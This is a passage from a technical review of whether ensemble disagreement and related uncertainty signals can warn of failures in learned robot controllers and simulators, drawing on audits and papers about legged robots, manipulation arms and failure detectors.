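Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, tested the claim about forecast error in two audits from November 2026. In the first, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs and training gradients exactly matched those of the published code. The main measurements of disagreement use the trained network and the recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking that Li and colleagues released. The recording yields 20 non-overlapping eight-second stretches.

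The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, but disagreement greatly understated the size of the errors. When disagreement was treated as a standard deviation, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the forecast, compared with the 68% expected if errors followed a bell curve. Disagreement would have to be 31 times larger to cover 68%.

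For an alarm, the ranking of scores matters more than their size. Multiplying every score by 31 would not change which moments score highest, and a threshold taken from normal runs would also be 31 times higher. But the correction rises from 6.6 at one step ahead to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so an engineer could not use a threshold set on one-step forecasts for two-second forecasts. An alarm that always looked the same distance ahead would avoid this problem.

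The figure of 0.90 also overstates how well disagreement identifies bad moments, because both disagreement and error grow as a forecast gets longer. Suppose two forecasts have errors of 1 and 2 at step 10, with disagreements of 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. At step 100, their errors are 10 and 12 and their disagreements are 2.0 and 1.9. At both steps, the forecast with the larger error has the lower disagreement, yet the rank correlation over all four points is 0.6.

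In the second audit, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 with both the run and the forecast depth held fixed (95% interval 0.32 to 0.58). This moderate correlation may slightly understate how useful disagreement would be as an alarm, because holding the run fixed also removes real differences between easy and difficult runs. For forecasts one step ahead, where depth can't play a role, the rank correlation across the 20 stretches was 0.83. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the step number or the size of the network's predicted change, neither of which needs an ensemble.

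All of these figures may be too optimistic, because nobody outside the original team knows which data the released network was trained on, and that data could include the same 200 seconds.

### Why the disagreement was too small

Singh found three separate causes. The first appears even in predictions one step ahead, before errors can build up. At that point, the average squared error was 174 times what the disagreement implied. One possible reason is that all five heads make the same mistake, perhaps because the network's design cannot represent some part of the robot's motion.

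The shared network makes it more likely that all the heads will make the same mistake. Each of the five heads shares 89% of its parameters with the others, and all of them work from a single summary of the robot's recent past. If that summary leaves out a slipping foot, none of the heads can take it into account. Singh also trained five complete networks separately. At 100 steps, their disagreement came twice as close to matching the size of their error, but it was still much too small. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, which may explain part of the improvement.

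The third cause is how the released code makes long forecasts. After each step, it averages the five heads' predictions and feeds that average to every head as the next input. Suppose the heads predict forward speeds between 0.98 and 1.02 metres per second when the true speed will be 0.90. Each head starts the next step from 1.00, so their earlier differences disappear while the error of 0.10 remains. After 100 steps, disagreement still reflects only the latest step, but the error has been growing for two seconds. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

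RWM-U has a second uncertainty estimate, which fared even worse. Each head also outputs a standard deviation σ, meant to represent noise. During training, the code draws a random sample from the head's predicted bell curve and penalises its squared distance from the true value. On average, the penalty is:

expected penalty = (prediction − true value)² + σ²

The penalty is always lowest when σ is zero, however noisy the data are. In the released network, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step forecast error. Li and colleagues took this low value to mean that the robot's motion contains little noise. Only the disagreement between heads affects the controller's reward, so this mistake did not affect the controller's training.

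Rescaling the predicted standard deviations afterwards partly worked. Singh fitted one multiplier for each forecast length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of the 68% target at every length tested. For 100-step forecasts, coverage at two standard deviations was 84%, short of the 95% target. This was because very large errors, which probably matter most for safety, were more common than a bell curve predicts.

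### Forecast alarms without falls

The recording can't show whether disagreement predicts falls, because the robot never falls in it. It trots on flat ground throughout, and a thigh touches the ground in only one of 10,000 rows.

Singh tested alarms meant to sound when a forecast had become worse than assuming that the robot would stay as it was. Neither of the two alarms with a published AUROC used ensemble disagreement. One checked whether the predicted joint angles and speeds were consistent, and its AUROC was 0.54. The other measured how quickly small differences between forecasts grew, and its AUROC was 0.50. A plain step counter had an AUROC of 0.64.

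A related test did use disagreement, replacing the forecast state with the true one when disagreement was high. The resulting forecasts were less accurate than forecasts corrected equally often on a fixed schedule, possibly because disagreement rose only after an error had built up.

### Better forecasts, worse walking

Singh next checked whether smaller forecast errors produce controllers that stay upright, by training new controllers in various learned simulators and then running them in a separate physics model of ANYmal D. The controller released by Li and colleagues fell in only 1 of 80 runs in that physics model. The falls in this test are actual control failures, but they happened in simulation.

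The main experiment used 18 copies of the released learned simulator, each with a little extra training on data from the physics model. All 18 forecast the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet in 13 of them, most of the controllers failed to walk properly, scoring below 0.15, compared with 0.07 for standing still and 0.94 for the released controller. At the original learning rate, 20 small training updates were enough to cause these failures. Only two of the copies forecast better than the original 100 steps ahead, so long-range errors may explain some of the failures.

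Singh trained another simulator from scratch on six million steps of data, and it was more accurate than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps. The released controller fell in 39% of the imagined runs in Singh's simulator but never fell in the released simulator.

Average error on recorded walking is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a new controller tries unusual movements. Singh trained three controllers in rebuilt single-network simulators. The simulators predicted falls in at most 0.2% of runs, but the controllers fell in every run in the physics model. The simulators had learned from a recording of perfect walking, which contained no falls. The released network has an output meant to predict falls, but it missed all eight falls on which Singh tested it, even when given the robot's true movements up to the last 0.2 seconds. Singh does not report how much the five heads disagreed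 before those falls, which would have been a small but direct test of a disagreement alarm.

Disagreement did help identify which simulators would produce controllers that could walk. Singh ran the released controller inside the original simulator and the 18 copies, and ranked these simulators by how much their heads disagreed. Simulators with less disagreement tended to produce controllers that walked better, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but those with lower one-step and eight-step errors tended to produce controllers that walked worse.

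This ranking compares whole simulators rather than moments before a fall. One fairly mundane explanation is that the training reward subtracts disagreement, so a simulator whose heads disagree more makes walking less rewarding. In one simulator trained from scratch, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the controller learned to end each imagined run at once, which shortened the runs from 228 steps to one. Singh also warns that all 19 simulators came from the same original, so disagreement may only measure how far each copy had moved from it.

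### An ensemble that predicts falls

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks, called safety critics, on actual failures. The networks estimate the probability that a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot weighing about 15 kilograms, will avoid a fall or another failure that ends the run in the near future. Looking half a second ahead worked best. In the tests, the robot was pushed at random on flat and uneven ground.

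The safety score gives more weight to the most pessimistic critics, and with the published settings it amounts to the average of the lowest two of the five estimates. If the critics output 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, their ordinary average is 0.68, but the safety score is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds, although it wouldn't if all five critics output 0.68, which gives the same ordinary average. Disagreement can therefore affect whether the alarm sounds, but the score is mainly a prediction of failure.

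Ju and colleagues compared this with their own version of SafeFall, a 2025 method that predicts when a humanoid robot will fall so that it can move into a protective posture. In the published error rates, a "false positive" is an unsafe run that the predictor classified as safe, so the table below relabels the rates in the usual terms.

| Ground and predictor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average lead time |
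|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, ensemble | 92% | 7.4% | 0.60 s |
| Flat, SafeFall | 83% | 1.6% | 0.24 s |
| Uneven, ensemble | 82% | 6.1% | 0.50 s |
| Uneven, SafeFall | 75% | 1.3% | 0.34 s |

The ensemble caught more failures and gave earlier warnings, but it also raised more than four times as many false alarms. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports an accuracy of 62% for the ensemble on flat ground. An ensemble that recognised 92% of unsafe runs and 92.6% of safe ones would have an accuracy between those two numbers. The paper does not explain why the reported accuracy is so much lower.

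Both error rates cover only the last five steps of each run, a tenth of a second. A warning that late would do little to prevent a fall. The false-alarm rate also leaves out almost all of a safe ten-second run, so the rate over a full run could be much higher than 7.4%.

The difference in lead time may have little to do with using an ensemble. SafeFall's network learned to label only the last 0.1 seconds before a fall as unsafe, while the critics learned to predict much further ahead. SafeFall also needs less warning, because its robot only has to prepare for the impact. On flat ground, the ensemble's average lead time was longer than its half-second prediction horizon, so some alarms must have been too early to be correct by the critics' own definition, unless this test used a longer horizon.

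### Did disagreement carry the signal?

Ju and colleagues do not report results for a single critic, for the ordinary average of all five critics or for disagreement alone. Any of these might have predicted falls about as well as the pessimistic average.

Disagreement alone can also be expected to work badly with this type of ensemble, because the critics may agree that the robot is about to fall. If all five predict a 5% chance of staying up, their disagreement is zero, just as it is when they all predict 95%. Disagreement would be highest somewhere in between, when only some of the critics predict a fall. An alarm based only on disagreement could sound at that point and then stop as the fall became certain. This problem doesn't arise in the same way with steering networks, which output commands rather than predictions of failure.

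The safety filter uses disagreement in a way that is nearly the opposite of a handoff. When the controller's next action looks unsafe, the filter changes it by:

correction = shortfall × a ÷ (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

The shortfall is how far the action falls below the safety requirement, and a gives the direction in which changing the action would raise predicted safety fastest. The disagreement σ is the standard deviation of the critics' outputs, and λ is 1,000. Because σ is in the denominator, more disagreement leads to a smaller correction, which is meant to allow more leeway when the critics are unsure. If their outputs are probabilities, σ²/λ is at most about 0.00025, so the effect would usually be negligible.

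In a plot of one run, disagreement peaked as predicted safety dropped sharply. In a plot of another, which used a different version of the critics, disagreement rose while the robot was in little danger, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. The full system kept the robot upright more often than a controller without a filter, but that result reflects the combined effect of the critics, the filter and the extra training.

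### High uncertainty in the middle of a jump

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of uncertainty rising when nothing is wrong. The paper describes a physical Unitree Go2 trained to cross gaps and climb platforms using a depth camera. If the camera image becomes unreliable, the robot ignores it and walks by its sense of its own joints and movement. The robot then has a backup way of walking, although the same network produces the actions in both cases.

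PROOF has no ensemble. A single network estimates features of the terrain from the camera images, together with a variance for each estimate. Its training penalty is:

penalty = [error² ÷ variance + ln(variance)] ÷ 2

The penalty is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so training does not push the variance to zero as it did in RWM-U. In one jump across a gap, the variance was low before take-off, rose sharply in the air and fell again after landing. The camera was working normally, but the edge of the gap had moved out of view, which made the terrain harder to estimate. An alarm with a threshold on this variance could have switched off the camera input during a successful jump.

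Wang and colleagues avoid this by training another small network to decide whether to ignore the camera, based on the variance, the terrain estimate and the robot's own movement. They tested it in simulation on individual steps.

| Camera images | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of corruption used in training | 99.6% | 96.9% | 0.4% |
| New types of corruption | 99.7% | 76.0% | 0.3% |
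| Clean images while jumping and climbing | – | – | 0.4% |

These figures are for detecting corrupted images. They do not show how often the robot would have fallen, and many robots could walk across flat ground despite a corrupted image.

Most of PROOF's robustness came from learning to walk without the camera. On five types of simulated terrain with corrupted images, a version that had never practised this completed none of its runs. A version that had practised it but had neither the variance nor the switch completed 85% on average, and the full system completed 99%.

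The physical robot went through 180 short trials with six kinds of visual disturbance, such as a flashlight, a waving mirror and artificial motion blur. It failed in seven, all while climbing stairs and five of them with motion blur. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the switch had turned off the camera input in those seven trials. The switch may have missed the disturbance, or the robot may have fallen back to blind walking and failed anyway. The trials also had no comparison without the switch, so the number of falls it prevented is unknown.

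### Uncertain footholds

Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, came closer to using ensemble disagreement on a physical walking robot. (This is a different Singh from the author of the audits.) Their system predicts where the four feet of a Unitree Go1 will land, given the ground ahead and the commanded speed. It uses three networks with 20 dropout passes each and takes the variance over all 60 predictions, so only part of the uncertainty comes from differences between networks. Training also encourages high variance when the prediction error is high, which ordinary ensemble training doesn't do. The robot's route planner avoids places where the predicted footholds are uncertain.

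The networks learned only from walking on flat ground at constant speeds. In simulation on wavy, stepped and spiky ground, foothold errors were larger in the stretches with high uncertainty in all nine runs, usually by a few centimetres. When the physical robot crossed low platforms and a ramp, errors were larger in the uncertain stretches in three of nine runs, the same in two and smaller in four. High uncertainty was therefore not a reliable sign on the physical robot that a foothold prediction was worse than usual, although errors were still larger in the stretches it identified than in those identified by a simple measure of ground roughness.

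Singh and colleagues also report up to 37% lower "feasibility error" in simulation, which is the difference between how stable the robot should be at its predicted footholds and how stable it is at its actual ones. A robot could have a low error while standing in an unstable position if the network had predicted that position correctly. Without one of the ten runs, the reduction compared with a planner that only avoided obstacles drops from 37% to about 22%. The paper gives no fall rates for any of the planners, in simulation or on the robot.

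## Failures that occurred while the ensemble agreed

Nearly every alarm described so far missed some failures, but few studies examined why. The position alarm on the surgical robot, for instance, missed only 2 of 21 failures, too few to sort by cause. Most of the evidence therefore comes from indirect tests, where researchers either removed one signal from a combined alarm or collected failures of a particular kind. Disagreement can stay low because the robot is at a familiar but difficult step, because it keeps doing something useless, because every network predicts the same bad outcome, or because all the networks make the same mistake.

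### Familiar steps with little room for error

Disagreement doesn't measure how precisely a robot has to move, and Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger to address this. When a robot threads a ring over a peg, every demonstration includes the moment when the ring meets the peg, so the networks have plenty of examples and should agree. But an error of a few millimetres that would be harmless in free space can wedge the ring against the side of the peg. Bringing a fork close to someone's mouth is difficult for the same reason.

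ThriftyDAgger's alarm therefore responds to risk as well as disagreement. Another network estimates Q, the probability that the robot will complete the task if it takes action a in state s:

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

The estimate is slightly lower when success is further away, but the reduction is less than 2% even over the longest run in the study. Hoque and colleagues also trained versions that each left out one signal, on two simulated tasks.

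| Signals used | Ring on peg, robot alone | Ring on peg, person on call | Stacking blocks, robot alone | Stacking blocks, training runs with a person on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 52 of 100 | 111 of 120 |
| Disagreement only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 31 of 100 | 47 of 79 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 100 | 23 of 69 |

The robot's success rates when it acts alone show how much it learned from the person's help, not how many failures the alarm caught. On the ring task, the version with both signals received 4,153 human actions during training, while the version with only disagreement received 936. The version with both signals may have done better simply because it had more corrections to learn from.

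The runs with a person on call are more informative. On the ring task, two of 20 runs with disagreement only failed and none with both signals did, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap is much larger in block stacking, where 32 of 79 training runs failed with disagreement only, compared with 9 of 120 with both signals.

The alarm did not necessarily miss those 32 failures, however, because the risk estimate also helps decide when the person gives control back. On the ring task, removing the estimate barely changed the number of requests per successful run (1.39 instead of 1.35), but it cut the person's help from 21.3 actions per run to 9.8. Some runs may have failed because the person gave control back too early. The robot's own controller was probably worse too, since it had learned from fewer corrections.

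Disagreement was still the more useful of the two signals. With a person on call, the version that used only disagreement succeeded more often on both tasks than the version that used only risk. On the ring task, risk triggered about 40% of the full version's requests while disagreement was below its threshold. That share mostly reflects the settings, which allowed each signal to trigger in about 1% of steps. Nobody checked how many of those moments would have led to a failure.

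Hoque and colleagues tested the effect of adding a risk signal only in simulation. In their physical experiment, a surgical robot used both signals while routing a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with a person on call. They compared it with a robot that a person watched continuously, which also succeeded in all 15 runs with help.

### Steady behaviour that achieves nothing

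*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two groups. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing its plan. For example, it may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until it collides. In a failure to make progress, the plan is steady but doesn't accomplish the task. The robot may stall, drift away or confidently put an object in the wrong place. The paper's failure detector, Sentinel, has a separate check for each group.

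The consistency check is for erratic failures. In the standard set-up, a diffusion policy plans 16 steps, carries out eight and plans again, so the second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one. Sentinel generates a batch of possible plans each time, measures the statistical distance D between the overlapping parts of successive batches, and adds up the distances over the run:

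score = D(batch 1, batch 2) + D(batch 2, batch 3) + …

Comparing whole batches prevents an alarm when the policy randomly picks a different but equally good route. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs.

To detect runs in which the robot fails to make progress, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images. The prompt includes a description of the task, its time limit, and a question about whether the robot is failing. Each table cell below gives recall, then the false-alarm rate.

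| Test | Consistency check | Vision-language check | Either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly failures to make progress | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
| Covering an object, mostly failures to make progress | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Pushing a chair (physical robot) | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

The percentages for the covering test are consistent with a total of 34 failures. The consistency check caught four of these and the vision-language check caught 29. In the physical test, the consistency check caught eight of the ten failures and the vision-language check caught nine. Agia and colleagues grouped failures by how they had changed the set-up rather than by labelling each run, so the groups probably overlap. This may be why the consistency check caught 65% of the box-closing failures that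 were supposed to be steady.

The vision-language check was slow. When the box had an unfamiliar size, it flagged erratic failures after 21 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds for the consistency check. Agia and colleagues ran both checks on recordings, so these times apparently leave out the 14 seconds GPT-4o took on average to answer. The choice of model also mattered. In the covering test, GPT-4o raised a false alarm in 95% of successful runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 7% after the researchers combined several prompts. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

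The 12% in the covering test doesn't estimate what an ensemble would catch, because Sentinel's consistency check compares one network's plans at successive moments, whereas an ensemble compares several networks at the same moment. Suppose someone has moved the object, and one network steadily reaches for its old position while another steadily reaches for the new one. The two networks disagree at every step, but Sentinel's check doesn't raise an alarm because each network is consistent over time. Conversely, if five networks all switch from left to right at the same instant, the consistency check responds and the ensemble's variance stays near zero. In the physical tests of velocity-field disagreement, disagreement between two networks caught far more failures than Sentinel's consistency score did.

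The underlying problem does apply to ensembles. If all five networks steadily place the cover in the same wrong spot, neither score rises, because neither measures whether the task is getting done. It is unknown how often separately trained networks behave this way. Agia and colleagues chose not to train several policies because of the computation required.

### Failures that every network foresees

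Some ensembles predict what will happen next instead of choosing actions. Their members can agree because they all predict failure, as with the walking robot's critics, which predict falls. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* addresses this by estimating danger and disagreement separately.

The filter relies on a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how each action will change z. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives a margin m(z), which is negative when the robot has failed. The safety value S then looks ahead:

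S(z) = the smaller of m(z) and the best S(next z) that any action can reach

S is positive if some sequence of actions avoids failure and negative if failure is unavoidable. This description omits the discount factor used in training. An ensemble of small networks predicts the next z. The filter replaces the robot's action with a safer one if the networks' disagreement is above its threshold or if S is too low.

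Each condition covers cases that the other would miss. In one test, a physical robot arm pulled a block out of a Jenga tower. The training data included 90 runs that ended in failure. If the arm repeats a push that toppled the tower in those runs, the networks should all predict the collapse, so disagreement is low and only the safety value can trigger the filter. If the push is unfamiliar, the world model may predict nonsense. In a simpler test with a simulated car, it predicted that a car driving into an unfamiliar danger zone would suddenly appear somewhere safe. When this happens, the safety value is misleadingly high, and only disagreement can trigger the filter.

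A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each cell gives the share of runs that failed, then the share that ran out of time.

| Controller and blocks | No filter | Safety value only | Successful runs only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, standard blocks | 41%, 1% | 30%, 1% | 28%, 1% | 20%, 8% |
| Diffusion policy, standard blocks | 44%, 4% | 51%, 7% | 38%, 12% | 15%, 28% |
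| Reinforcement learning, varied blocks | 52%, 0% | 49%, 0% | 46%, 7% | 22%, 14% |
| Diffusion policy, varied blocks | 58%, 25% | 62%, 20% | 53%, 18% | 31%, 31% |

The full filter had the fewest failures in every row, but many of the runs it kept from failing did not succeed. With the diffusion policy on standard blocks, failures fell by 29 percentage points and unfinished runs rose by 24, so the success rate only went from 52% to 57%.

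The column for successful runs only is the closest the study came to removing the safety value, but that version also had different training data. It was trained on 1,500 successful runs instead of 3,000 mixed ones, so every failure was unfamiliar to it. An ensemble trained on failures might predict many of them and agree, so a disagreement threshold alone could do worse than this column suggests.

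The simulated car gives better evidence on foreseen failures. The researchers trained the filter on 1,000 expert drives that avoided all danger, plus a varying number of random drives that sometimes entered it. They measured how well the filter separated safe states from unsafe ones. With no random drives, the safety value alone had a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, and adding disagreement raised it to 84%. With ten random drives, disagreement raised it from 79% to 93%. With 500 or more, enough to cover the danger well, balanced accuracy was 97% with or without disagreement.

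On the physical arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the Jenga tower. The arm failed again in 82% of the replays with the safety value alone, compared with 8% with the full filter. The researchers didn't test disagreement alone here, so the results don't show how many foreseen collapses it would have missed. They also don't show how often the filter would interfere with a good move, because all 50 sequences had ended in a collapse. A filter that blocked every movement would have had a failure rate of 0%.

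The filter also stops the arm so that a person can take over if even its own backup action produces high disagreement. In demonstrations, the arm carried on when the target block had a new colour and stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. The paper gives no counts for this rule.

### The same mistake in every network

Variance measures only how far the networks are from one another, so an error they all share leaves no trace in it. If y is the correct output, then:

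average of (aᵢ − y)² = (ā − y)² + V

The left side is the average squared error of the individual networks. It equals V plus the squared error of their average, which can be any size. Suppose the five steering networks from the opening section output 1.8 to 2.2 degrees on a bend that requires 5 degrees. V is 0.02, as it was on the familiar road, but the squared error of their average is 9. Adding networks won't help if they have the same design and training data and so make the same mistake.

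No control study appears to have isolated shared error and counted the failures it caused. In another version of the car test, the danger zone never appeared in the training data, so the safety filter could detect it only by disagreement among ten networks. The filter still classified 4.9% of unsafe states as safe. This is a rough upper limit on the share missed because of shared error in that test, since mistakes in learning the safety value may also have contributed and the paper doesn't separate the two.

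The same test shows that networks can all miss a danger when they depend on the same component. The researchers replaced the ensemble with a single network that estimates how common a situation was in the training data. This network classified 12.3% of unsafe states as safe when it received the current state and the action, and 43.8% when it received only the world model's prediction of the next state. The world model probably turns unfamiliar futures into familiar-looking ones. An ensemble that used only those predictions would have the same problem, because every member would receive the same wrong but familiar-looking input. The walking robot's five output heads had a similar weakness, since they all depended on one shared network.

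### Would a lower threshold catch them?

Networks almost never agree exactly, so a lower threshold could flag these failures. It would distinguish them from normal operation only if disagreement scores are higher beforehand.

Suppose disagreement scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 in successful runs and 11 before failures at a familiar but difficult step, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The precision values in the table are for a failure rate of one run in ten.

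| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2% | 1% | 51% | 29% |
| 13 | 16% | 7% | 55% | 21% |
| 11 | 50% | 31% | 60% | 15% |
| 9 | 84% | 69% | 57% | 12% |

Lowering the threshold from 15 to 9 raises recall from 2% to 84%, but the alarm then sounds in more than two-thirds of successful runs. Its precision is barely above the 10% that an alarm in every run would achieve. No threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 60%, because the two curves overlap too much.

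Scores before a failure can also be lower than normal. If a robot has stalled and every network outputs almost no movement, their outputs differ little. If such failures had a mean score of 6, a threshold of 9 would catch 7% of them and raise a false alarm in 69% of successful runs. Agia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the covering test when they used the variance of one policy's sampled plans as an alarm. It caught none of the failures and sounded in 23% of the successful runs. Lowering the threshold would have kept those false alarms and possibly added more. The variance came from a single network, though, so an ensemble's might have behaved differently.

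The car test measured the effect of changing an ensemble's threshold, again with a danger zone absent from the training data. Each row gives shares of states, not of whole drives.

| Disagreement threshold | Unsafe states passed as safe | Safe states flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by 0.3 | 56.1% | 1.3% |
| As set from normal data | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 3.3% | 14.8% |

A threshold that is too high is dangerous, but lowering it from the calibrated level caught only another 1.6% of unsafe states and more than doubled the false alarms. Looser thresholds also barely raised recall in the later test of the surgical alarm.

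A lower threshold can help when disagreement rises before a failure but crosses the threshold too late. This may explain some of the lane-keeping failures that the ensembles missed at three seconds but caught at one. Researchers could check by comparing the scores before missed failures with scores from successful runs at the same stage of the task. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, no threshold will separate them, and the alarm needs another source of information, such as an estimate of risk or a check on the robot's progress. A second signal also adds false alarms. In Sentinel's test with erratic box-closing failures, the two checks had false-alarm rates of 6% and 9% separately and 13% together.
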